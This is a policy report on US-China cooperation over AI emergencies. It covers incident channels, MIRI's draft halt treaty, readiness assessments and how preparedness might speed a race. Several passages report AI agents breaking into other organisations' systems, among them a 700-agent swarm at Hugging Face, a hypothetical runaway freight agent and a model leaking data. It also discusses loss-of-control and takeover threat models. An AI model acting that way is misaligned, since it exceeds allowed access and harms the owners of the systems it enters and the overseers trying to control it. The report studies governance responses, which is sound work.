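The Venice statement makes the broadest proposal for mutual help. Each state would first create an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory. These authorities would then write a global contingency plan together and commit to registering models, reporting incidents and setting tripwires, which are agreed signs that trigger action. An international body would ensure that states adopted a minimum set of these measures, and countries could pressure those that did not by restricting access to their markets.

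The IDAIS signatories leave the contents of the contingency plan to later negotiation. They do not say who could ask a foreign government to disconnect a server, how much evidence the request would need or who would compensate a company for a false alarm. Whether the plan worked in the freight case would depend on the answers, because Malaysia wanted proof before it disconnected a paying customer. Even the first step is unfinished, since American authorities currently lack a quick and lawful way to shut down a data centre.

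A Chinese think tank has already made something close to a request for help, and was refused. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found unknown flaws in widely used software. It withheld the model from the public and started Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use it to strengthen their own systems. By July the project covered 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive had refused the think tank access, MacCarthy and Schonander report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). They accept that access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves but want the subject kept out of the talks because it is politically impossible in Washington.

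In an emergency, a government could offer something smaller than a whole model. If a runaway agent were exploiting a specific flaw, the United States could send China a description of the flaw and a patch. But the description would also help Chinese hackers break into American computers that had not yet been patched, so American officials would have to weigh how fast the agent was spreading against how fast their own networks could install the patch.

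States could also help each other before anything goes wrong. The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to publish their latest research on AI alignment and control. It argues that better control techniques give no lasting competitive advantage, and that keeping them secret makes it more likely that someone else builds a model nobody can control. It would consider having the United States publish some of this work even if China published nothing, since Chinese developers might build the techniques into the open-weight models they release. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) is more cautious. It finds that the danger of cooperating depends heavily on the area of research, because some safety work can advance dangerous capabilities or reveal sensitive information.

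### Agreeing in advance to slow or stop

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They want the tools developed before anyone decides whether to use them, so that governments and companies have "the option to buy time". No single company or country can easily take that option alone, because its competitors would carry on.

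The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to address this. The other two outcomes it sought were a regular working group on slowing development and a joint statement by the two presidents about loss of control. It notes that China had already suggested "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. But on 8 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom Trump had chosen to lead the American delegation, rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

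Others want firmer commitments. Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on guardrails and global standards for frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Three civil-society groups issued AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* during the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build ever more capable successors. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

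Agreements to slow down AI development need much stronger verification than a hotline does, because breaking them does more damage. A rival loses some time if a government keeps quiet about an incident, but it may lose the technological lead if that government secretly keeps training more powerful models. None of the three documents on slowing down from summer and autumn 2026 explains in detail how this verification would work.

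### Halting development instead

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Researchers at MIRI, an American nonprofit, believe that developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence. The treaty would halt dangerous development before any emergency occurred and keep it halted until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades.

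The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. States would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. The upper limit is low enough to prevent anyone from training another model even on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. People could still use existing models.

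Limits on computing power would weaken over time because researchers keep finding more efficient training methods. The draft relies on an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it would fall to a hundredth in a little over four years, and a training run too small to require monitoring could then match one that the treaty had banned at the start. MIRI's researchers therefore also want to ban research that makes training more efficient.

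Inspectors could check the chips more easily than the research. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Governments would rely on intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers to detect forbidden research. MIRI's researchers think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. States would respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions first, and could then disrupt the violator's project by other means.

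The draft rejects relying on defence and resilience. Some AI-enabled weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be cheap to use and nearly impossible to defend against. Even where defenders can eventually win, attackers may get powerful AI before defenders finish repairing their systems. This is a good reason not to depend on preparedness alone, but preparedness would still be necessary under a halt. MIRI's researchers admit that a secret project could defeat their treaty, and governments would then need emergency plans quickly.

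They also acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up some benefits of AI, ending the American lead and risking leaks of sensitive information to inspectors, and they see no political will for it yet. The draft may already need revision. It controls training but not the use of existing models. They argue that states must act before anyone has trained a system that can do much of AI research by itself, because after that states would have to monitor how people use models, which requires more intrusive inspections. By September 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, a leading AI company had said that models were already starting to automate the development of their successors.

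### What should US-China talks aim for?

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments confirmed that they would hold official talks on AI. Bessent described the aim as best practices to keep models away from "nonstate actors". That aim covers terrorists and criminals but leaves out loss of control and accidents that one country mistakes for an attack.

Writing for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander argue that two more ambitious aims are out of reach until the United States and China have rebuilt a minimum of trust. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants mutual limits, with some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants a mechanism for managing crises, with red lines on AI-enabled cyberattacks, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and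 use by non-state groups.

They propose that technical experts meet regularly to discuss a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and AI failures that could cripple essential services. Neither side would make concessions. Instead, they borrow an idea from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called "parallel" action, in which each country adopts safety measures for its own reasons, without requiring the other to do the same. Their example is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They say the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement but not the policy, which each already favoured.

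They also want to avoid a repeat of the official talks in Geneva in May 2024, where the United States sent technical experts, China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. They propose that each delegation include both senior officials and technical experts. They would also keep export controls, access to American models and any pressure on China to restrict its open models out of the talks. McGuire agrees that export controls should stay out of the talks, but he also wants Washington to tighten them to preserve the largest possible lead. Beijing is unlikely to accept limits in the safety talks while Washington tries to slow China's AI industry by other means.

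Parallel action works for measures that benefit a state whatever its rival does, such as testing its own models for dangerous abilities. Parallel action does not work for slowing AI development, since Bessent's stated reason for refusing to slow down was that China would carry on. Only a promise to slow down if China does too could answer that objection, and MacCarthy and Schonander rule out conditional promises.

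Incident warnings are a harder case for MacCarthy and Schonander, because the country that receives a warning gets most of the benefit while the sender is embarrassed. A government that expects no warnings in return has little reason to send any. They seem to recognise this when they suggest that the two sides might commit to contacting each other between meetings if something urgent happened. That is close to a hotline, so they disagree with Triolo mostly about red lines.

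The Center for American Progress doubts that trust has to come first and argues that self-interest is enough. Its reasoning is that AI-caused chaos could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and that the party probably sees a careless American company as the most likely cause. This is a guess about how Chinese leaders think, although Xi did say in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control. Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, finds it remarkable that the United States and China went more than two years without official talks on AI, and urges both governments to move quickly. Self-interest might well be enough for a hotline, but for a slowdown each side would also need a way to catch the other cheating.

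People also disagree about whether small steps should lead to larger ones. MIRI's plan would begin with confidence-building measures, which are limited steps such as notifications or visits that reduce mistrust, in the hope of moving towards a full halt. R Street fears that talks will lead to limits. It points out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, and the later ban on biological weapons both began as talks, and it warns that rivals could overtake the United States if it agreed to restrain its AI companies. American opponents of limits may also turn against a hotline if they come to see it as the first stage of a halt. MacCarthy and Schonander would reduce that risk by keeping any negotiations over regulation in a separate forum.

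A government can also prepare for cooperation before deciding how far it should go. RAND's contingency-planning paper of May 2026 starts from the premise that the United States benefits from keeping future engagement with China possible, and proposes five lines of work for doing so, according to Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026). Washington could begin this work without Beijing's consent, even while talks were stalled.

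## What have governments agreed so far?

By mid-November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to warn each other of AI incidents, but they had not said publicly which incidents would count or who would receive the warnings. The agreement still went further than most earlier ones on AI risk, which were statements of principle.

### Early statements and talks

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, 2026). They recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but did not agree on any emergency procedures.

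American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the meeting "constructive", according to China Daily. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser at the time, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that it produced no significant results, though the officials identified areas of risk that needed more work.

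China and the United States seem to have wanted different things from the Geneva talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, as earlier climate talks had done, while Washington treated them as specialised work on managing risk. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the disappointing result on the diplomats in China's delegation. Asia Society faults both sides because neither sent an institution that had both technical expertise and authority over frontier models. If that is right, a more technical Chinese delegation would not have been enough. The Geneva channel ended when the Biden administration left office.

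In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan says this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere, so China would be visibly disagreeing with Russia if it accepted. At that pace, an incident channel agreed in September 2026 would not have working rules until late 2027.

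### From the Beijing summit to the New York talks

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's summary of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. Asia Society reads the omission as an early sign that Washington was less prepared for the talks. It might also just reflect the summary's intended audience of workers, farmers and industry. By July, China's foreign ministry had not commented publicly on the talks since May, according to Quartz (2026).

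That month OpenAI and Anthropic began disclosing that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reports that the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, involved a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that his team had first tried to defend itself with closed American models. The models' safeguards blocked this, so the team used an open model from China (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). In an emergency, then, the most useful tool may come from a rival country. Both governments were considering measures that could block access to such tools. Quartz reports that Washington was exploring limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight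 models, while Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access to China's most capable models.

Also in July, AI company employees asked Washington in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support international tools for slowing AI development. In September, Trump and Xi agreed only to exchange views and set up a channel for incidents, and did not take up the letter's request.

#### China's new organisation

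In the same month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi had promoted the idea at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders the previous November. Qiao and colleagues report that the chair of the conference held alongside the signing called for early warning, emergency response and international mechanisms for managing crises. These aims overlap with joint planning, but a chair's statement does not bind the member states.

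None of the founding members is a major Western democracy. According to Roytburg, the organisation appeals to developing countries mainly as a way to share AI more widely. Pakistan, one of the founders, warned the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Countries that hold this view may distrust an emergency plan that restricts models or chips, even if its purpose is safety.

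#### Talks about AI inside talks about trade

American and Chinese officials resumed contact on AI around the start of September. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met China's science minister at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where both countries signed principles on emerging technologies, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. But on 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of running "malicious campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models by collecting their output. China called the accusation groundless.

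On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York for trade talks. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the AI dialogue was now in place and that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how the notification system would work. China's commerce ministry confirmed on 24 September that the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" under their existing arrangements for trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held the Geneva talks on AI two years earlier, outside those arrangements.

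Putting AI inside the trade talks has some advantages, since the two teams already meet regularly and both presidents care about the results. But a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt work on AI emergencies, and either side could use AI safety as leverage. Roytburg reports that looser American controls on chip exports were among Xi's main requests that week.

### The incident channel

Trump said little in public before the September summit to suggest that an agreement was likely. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI, "exactly where it is", and claimed that China felt the same. Hours later, Xi said beside him at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control",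 according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026).

The summit ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly and colleagues wrote that day. Shortly before midnight in Washington, the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its own version on 26 September. The public record of the agreement is a few sentences in these two statements. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

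| | White House text | Chinese government text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

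The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News, but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference may not matter much while everyone knows what the Trump administration means. But an official who understood "superintelligence" as researchers usually do might think a channel for "SI incidents" did not cover a runaway agent built on an ordinary model.

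The two texts also differ on whether the talks already existed. The two countries' new Board of Trade gives some reason to read the word "established" cautiously. In September the White House said the board had gone into operation that week, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but China's commerce ministry dates its first meeting to 13 November, seven weeks later. Both governments said only that they had agreed to establish the incident channel.

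They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel if a military AI system malfunctioned during a standoff, because commanders would probably see the effects first. ABC News notes that the one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the channel could become the first US-China mechanism designed specifically for AI crises. He thinks the two sides need only accept that they share certain vulnerabilities, and don't have to trust each other first. He wants named points of contact, a shared way of classifying incidents and agreed emergency procedures, so that officials can establish facts and intentions early in a crisis.

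Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks such a mechanism is quite feasible but doubts that the two governments will use it effectively. He also notes that it leaves out private companies, and expects it to do little to reduce competition. He is probably right about competition, since neither text limits what anyone may build. The channel could still help prevent a war over a misunderstood accident, even if both countries kept racing.

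The channel is also much less than AI companies' leaders had asked for. On 23 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the Security Council to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. The United States and China started with an alert system that covers only their two countries. Starting there makes sense if the aim is to have something in place quickly, because a warning requires much less verification than a ban.

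### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described American aims more fully, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He added that "we should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

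The plan to compare testing methods was more specific than the September texts, which had mentioned only an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Bessent's stated purpose had also widened. In May he had talked about keeping models away from terrorists and criminals, but in November he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which comes much closer to addressing the danger of one country mistaking an accident for an attack. These were still one government's hopes, and on 12 November EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* described the channel as a proposal under development.

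Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump spoke about trade, Iran and American farmers in his opening remarks, amid new friction over advanced AI chips. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told Ng that it was easier to make progress on farm trade than on AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy to show results.

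It is unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* still listed the talks as due. Bessent had said that Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, so the governments may have counted that meeting as the next exchange. Or they may have held separate talks with little publicity. Either way, the dialogue has no known result to judge it by.

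The two presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Reports from November about the planned meeting don't mention an AI agreement for them to sign. The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027, which makes trade more urgent than AI for their negotiators.

### What the two governments have not said

The public statements do not specify how serious an incident must be to be raised through the channel. In September, Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security. A few days later, the White House text referred just to "SI incidents", and by November Bessent was describing them as "serious". His September wording could leave out a break-in at a single port, while the White House wording would cover it along with many minor failures.

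EconoTimes reports that Bessent wanted each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving "its models". In the hypothetical freight company case, the agent ran on an American frontier model, so the warning would presumably come from Washington. If the company had instead run an open-weight Chinese model on its own servers, the records and the power to stop the model would still be in the United States. Each government could then reasonably expect the other to send the warning.

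The public statements also don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The receiving government might have to acknowledge the message, keep it confidential or investigate on its own territory, or it might have no duties at all. In the case of the freight company's agent, the most valuable promise would be not to retaliate, or even make public accusations, while investigators compared records. It would also be the hardest to get, because the warning might be false.

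The two governments may have settled some of these details privately, and they have a reason to keep thresholds secret. Asia Society notes that the United States plans to classify its tests of models' hacking abilities because the thresholds could reveal something about American cyber operations. But if the details stay secret, a developer cannot prepare the information that officials would ask for, and Germany or Malaysia cannot plan around a channel whose rules they have never seen.

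### Could the channel work without the right institutions?

Asia Society argues that mistrust is only part of the problem. Officials also need institutions that can test models, judge threats to national security, weigh the effects on industry, conduct diplomacy and reach the country's leaders. Neither government has one body that does all this. In both countries, the people who understand frontier models best tend to have little authority, while agencies with more authority lack that expertise. Asia Society calls this the *expertise-authority gap*.

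Most of the US government's expertise in testing frontier models is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI has agreements with the leading developers but cannot order them to do anything or block a release. The White House pushed out CAISI's new director in April 2026, four days into the job, and officials reportedly told CAISI in June to pause publishing its evaluations. The National Security Agency has much more influence, but it would be an awkward partner for early talks with China because it is an intelligence agency that also conducts offensive hacking. The Treasury leads the talks because Trump trusts Bessent with the trade negotiations, but it has little history in AI policy and Bessent's staff is small.

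China has a similar problem. Its internet regulator controls online content and algorithms, the industry ministry sets technical standards, and separate ministries handle policing and intelligence. The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad but has neither the technical capacity nor the rank to direct the others. CAISI's nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes. Some of them test models, but the network itself does not. American officials therefore have no single technical counterpart in China.

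The events of September fit this argument fairly well. Asia Society had written that each government's choice of where to house the dialogue would show how it understood the problem. The governments put it under Treasury Secretary Bessent and a vice-premier responsible for finance and trade. Neither man runs an agency that could examine a runaway AI agent. If Bessent's office received a warning at night, it would have to find someone at CAISI or the National Security Agency who could interpret it, then someone with the legal power to act.

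Still, a government can send a useful warning without solving all its bureaucratic problems. One informed official with a working line to Beijing can explain that traffic from Virginia comes from a malfunctioning commercial agent. These problems matter more later, when the other side asks for evidence and several agencies have to agree on what to release. They also matter for comparing tests, since Chinese researchers have argued that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it, and officials in Washington can easily take this as a request for American technology.

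Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and to produce several connected arrangements. Technical bodies would compare evaluations, diplomats and security officials would oversee them, and the two countries would add limited confidence-building measures. The American officials running the process may leave before it is finished, as happened after Geneva.

### Groundwork in other places

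Both countries have already done some preparation at home. In April 2025, Xi told China's senior leaders to establish systems for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" in AI, according to Zhang and colleagues. China's National Emergency Response Plan, published two months earlier, named AI security among the areas that need monitoring and prevention. Later guidelines for generative AI follow the four phases of Chinese emergency law, which are preparation, early warning, response and recovery.

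These documents give Chinese officials terms for describing AI emergencies and place such emergencies within the wider system, but they don't yet amount to a plan for a catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues find that current rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and emergency preparedness remains underdeveloped. They recommend that regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to safeguards at set levels of danger. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes and say they are less interested in fire escapes. Their proposals are therefore mostly about prevention, and would leave open what Chinese officials should do once a model was out of control.

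The EU has more detailed rules for developers. Its code of practice covers four catastrophic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers that follow the code sort models into tiers by ability, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. They also estimate when they might build a model beyond the highest tier their models have reached, so authorities have time to prepare. The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It does not require EU governments to warn governments outside the EU, so a Chinese port would depend on European officials choosing to pass on the news.

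Government institutes from several countries have also tested models together through a body now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's AI Security Institute reported on a joint test of AI agents in July 2025, and in February 2026 the network published areas of agreement on automated testing. This work is mostly for prevention, though it should also help scientists understand each other's findings in an emergency. But Asia Society says American officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with Chinese AI safety researchers.

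#### How ready are countries to respond?

Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries on 22 measures of readiness for frontier AI risks, using public information up to 31 August 2026. They did this for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, with contributors from Chinese companies and from universities in several countries. The table shows the share of countries with "relatively stable arrangements" on the measures closest to emergency planning, and on a few others for comparison.

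| Measure | Share of the 24 countries |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Taking part in international bodies and shared standards | More than half |
| Responding to incidents, recovering and learning from them | Around 40% |
| Notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises | Under 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | Around one-quarter |
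| Limiting what AI systems can do once in use | About one-fifth |

Countries are much better prepared to look for problems than to respond to them. The low score for incident reporting is a particular problem for international warnings, because a government can't pass on incidents it doesn't hear about. Many countries take part in international meetings but have no routine way to notify each other. Richer countries scored higher overall, but the sample includes only three lower-middle-income or low-income countries, so it provides little evidence about the poorest states.

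The scores may be too high or too low. A country could look unprepared because it keeps its best emergency plans secret, or look prepared because it publishes impressive plans that nobody has rehearsed. Qiao and colleagues also left out military uses of AI. The assessment ended almost four weeks before Trump and Xi announced their channel, but the announcement would do little to prepare either country until officials had thresholds to apply and someone to call.

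## How could preparing for catastrophe speed up a race?

Closing the gaps that Qiao and colleagues found would take more testing, stronger defences and larger emergency agencies. This work could push countries to develop AI faster in at least five ways, only some of which depend on how a rival reacts. There is little direct evidence for any of the five, so it helps to ask what people would see if each were happening.

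### A rival mistakes defence for preparation to attack

The security dilemma applies to tools for dealing with runaway AI. If the United States scanned foreign networks for escaped AI agents, Chinese officials couldn't tell whether it planned to warn them or attack them. They might build their own scanning system, which the United States would take as evidence of hostile intent.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that this spiral is worst when defensive and offensive measures look alike and attacking is easier than defending. AI could produce the same problem with nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that AI may make it much easier to locate another country's missiles and submarines. A state that believes a rival can do this, even wrongly, might keep its weapons ready for immediate launch. Missile defence raised similar fears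 long before AI, and plans to sabotage a rival's AI project would raise them most directly.

If defensive steps were driving the competition, Chinese officials would presumably cite particular American measures to justify their own spending. They would also react more to tools for entering foreign networks than to food stockpiles. In public, they express a more general suspicion. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who think that Americans calling for a slowdown and Americans opposing one both want to contain China's AI industry. The article appeared in a state-run newspaper, so it is better evidence of the official line than of what military planners believe. Still, if Chinese officials see a call for caution as containment, they are unlikely to trust an American tool for shutting down AI systems abroad.

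There is less sign that China's preparations push the United States to race. China added AI security to its national emergency plan in February 2025, but American officials who argue for speed talk about China's models and don't seem to cite this change.

Many preparedness measures also give a rival little to fear. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, recommends protecting whistleblowers, rehearsing emergencies and reviewing incidents, none of which could disable a rival's servers. For more ambiguous measures, a government can explain what it is building before the rival discovers it, though the rival may not believe the explanation.

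### Safety work helps developers build stronger systems

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can help its developer make it more capable, even when everyone involved means well. This is capability spillover. To find out whether a model can hack a bank, for example, testers write realistic hacking tasks, give the model suitable tools and adjust their instructions until it performs as well as it can. The developer learns where the model is weak and can use the tasks to train it.

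Some people go further and argue that safety research requires more powerful AI, which makes preparation a reason to build it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe this argument fairly before criticizing it. Results from weak models may not hold for strong ones, so researchers need to study strong ones. Strong models might also do some of the research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human and use it to align more powerful systems. In its safety plan, Google DeepMind also expects help from future AI.

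Their reply uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The *safety range* is the highest level of ability that a developer can handle safely, and the *capability frontier* is the level it has reached. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays within the safety range. Testing can show that the frontier is about to exceed that range, but this helps only if the developer can stop. A developer in a race finds it hard to stop, so its tests lose much of their value.

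Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing also leaves less time to learn from each generation of models. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers get half as long to study a model before something more dangerous arrives. This is less clear if AI does most of the safety research, because a faster AI could do the same work in half the time. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competitors to put most of that AI labour into building stronger systems and fending off rivals.

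Serious spillover from safety work to AI capabilities would show up as developers training on published safety tests, or as rivals making unusual progress soon after a safety method became public. Such spillover probably explains little of the current pace of AI progress, because companies have strong commercial reasons to improve their models at programming and science even without safety tests. The risk is greater in narrow fields with few customers, such as the laboratory skills needed to make a pathogen, where a good set of test questions could also serve as a training plan.

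### Warnings make AI look like a decisive weapon

A scientist warns a president that AI could soon overpower humanity. The president concludes that whoever controls such a system could overpower any country, and funds a programme to build it first. A rival's spies notice the programme, and its leaders reach the same conclusion.

People who favour racing and people who fear an AI takeover have similar beliefs about how powerful AI could become. Those who favour racing usually want artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of intellectual work. They assume that it would give its owner a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough superiority to dominate the world. Those who fear a takeover assume that a system could have similar power without an owner. Some people hold both beliefs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that Sam Altman of OpenAI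 and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have each said a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states. Both men also warn about AI's dangers.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish the dangers of talking about an AI race from the dangers of having one and of somebody winning it. Talk alone can do harm because it makes AI look like a contest with one winner, leaves less room for careful discussion and may start an actual race. A race then encourages developers to cut corners on safety and makes conflict more likely. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh urge AI researchers to describe the technology in ways that encourage collaboration.

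Later critics have applied this to national security. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that belief in a decisive weapon is a reason for restraint, and Rendall and colleagues share the concern that talk of a race could start one. In international relations, *securitisation* is the process by which politicians turn an issue into a security threat. Politicians can partly choose how far to take it. For example, a government could treat AI that designs pathogens as a security matter without treating every better chatbot as one.

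American politicians and executives do talk about AI in these terms. Fortune (2026) reports that technology executives and lawmakers at a Washington conference in March 2026 agreed that the AI race was an existential battle, and that Senator Rick Scott framed winning it as a matter of life and death. In June the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee called America "the superhero" and China the "supervillain", according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. But these speakers were afraid that China would get ahead, and warnings about losing control of AI may have had little to do with that fear.

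A leader can want to win the AI race without believing warnings of catastrophe, though such warnings may still push some leaders to race. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that President Trump and his allies dismissed the AI companies' safety concerns as overblown or self-serving. Yet Trump also wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a line quoted by Pringle (2026) in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*.

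Evidence of danger can also bring rivals together. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) describes an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Bessent said the incident had helped make the Chinese realise how powerful the technology was, and he expected Beijing to agree to exchange warnings. This is an American official's guess about Chinese thinking, but it suggests that the effect of a warning depends on its content. Leaders have a reason to speed up if they hear that the loser of the race will be dominated, but a reason to talk if they hear that the winner may also lose control.

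### Feeling protected makes people take more risks

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known argument for risk compensation in 1975, when he wrote that American drivers responded to safer cars by driving less carefully, which cancelled much of the benefit. A government with good backup systems might likewise let AI companies run more dangerous experiments.

CNAS describes something close to this effect, but as an advantage. It notes that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear energy for decades, and argues that a well-practised response would keep individual AI setbacks from causing a panic that could set American AI back years. If that is right, a prepared country would resume development sooner after an accident than an unprepared one. This would not require anyone to become careless, because preparation would itself remove one of the things that slow a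 technology down. People who want AI development to slow could see that as a drawback, although relying on a badly handled disaster is a poor way to slow it.

Taking more risk is sometimes reasonable. If a shutdown system halves the expected damage from each experiment, a company could run 50% more experiments and still cause less expected harm than before. The extra risk becomes a problem if the protection doesn't work, which is a real possibility given how uncertain containment methods are, or if someone else bears the damage. For example, a country with large food reserves might tolerate accidents that would ruin a poorer neighbour.

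If risk compensation were happening, companies would cite their emergency measures when approving dangerous work, and well-prepared countries would adopt AI faster than similar countries that had prepared less. The little evidence that exists suggests that people take risks with or without protection. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, cites a survey of companies that were expanding their use of AI, in which only one in five said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Such companies are probably responding to competition and expected profits, and better emergency plans might not change their behaviour much.

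### Budgets create an interest in the threat

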